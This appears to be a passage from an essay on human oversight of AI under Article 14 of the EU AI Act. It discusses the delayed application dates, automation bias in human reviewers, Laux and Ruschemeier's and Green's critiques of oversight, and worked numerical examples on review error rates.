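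Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or asylum decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products and their safety components. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities, such as the one at the benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

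The same amendment weakened a related duty. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 makes the system's developer responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the overseers' workload and training, which also affect the bias. Another article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that employers share the developer's duty.

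Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could easily enforce it, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong approval does not prove bias. Experts could look for signs in the records, such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the file. They would also need to know which decisions were wrong, which can be disputed. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the developer's test. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, and European discrimination law does not depend on that threshold. A manager could not use such a case as a planted error, because it has no agreed answer.

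Developers may treat the duty as only a requirement to notify overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading it as requiring measures that reduce the bias, and they want technical standards to refer to current research. Research on warnings and failure training supports them, since participants who had only heard a warning did much worse than those who had seen failures.

Efforts to reduce automation bias can also make operators too suspicious. Suppose the operator catches half of the system's eight daily errors but overturns 10% of its 192 correct recommendations. She removes four errors and adds about 19, so the office makes about 23 wrong decisions a day instead of the eight it would make with no review.

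Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to separately confirm each match when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer independently missed 75% of the errors, both would miss 56% of them (0.75²), but if the same errors fooled both reviewers, they would still miss 75%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may help less than the 56% figure suggests.

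### Whether habitual users can do the job at all

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. If he is right, such a policy can do harm, because the promise of human review may lead an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable.

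Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the particular case. He relies on similar evidence, including an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Walter overstated the problem when he wrote that the AI Act ignored human error in oversight, since the draft law had mentioned automation bias since April 2021, as Laux and Ruschemeier note.

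In one study, airport screeners worked with software that detects explosives in cabin bags, and they missed most of the explosives for which it raised no alarm because they relied on it too much. This supports Green, since their situation is much closer to the operator's than that of screeners in another study, who searched images without a machine's recommendation. Those screeners found 79% of the smuggled items in covert tests despite doing the same task every day, which is why they seem to be a counterexample.

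A better reply is that people often fail because of their working conditions. Nobody can read a long file in two and a half minutes, whether or not they use the system every day. Employers can change the workload, training and feedback, and Bahner's experiment suggests some changes have large effects. This reply is compatible with Walter's proposal, because an employer who thinks better conditions will fix the problem can plant errors before and after the change and measure the difference.

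Laux and Ruschemeier raise the possibility that lawmakers accept some human error so that people still make the decisions. On that view, oversight may have value even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Weak review can also be better than none. An operator who catches a quarter of the errors still stops two wrong decisions a day, which helps as long as she rarely overturns correct ones. Her office would have to compare that benefit with what it could achieve by spending her salary on audits or a better system.

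Green's criticism is most convincing for the duty to detect gradual changes in performance. Suppose the system's error rate rises from 4% to 5% and the operator still notices a quarter of the errors. In a week of 1,000 outputs, she would notice 12 or 13 errors instead of about ten. That number normally varies by about three, so she could not tell the rise from chance even if she counted the errors she noticed perfectly. More attention would help somewhat, but even if she caught every error, she would expect 50 a week instead of 40, with a normal variation of about six, and could still easily mistake the rise for a bad week. Her office would need to combine results over many weeks or from many operators. She could still be the person who stops the system, as long as someone with the combined results tells her when.
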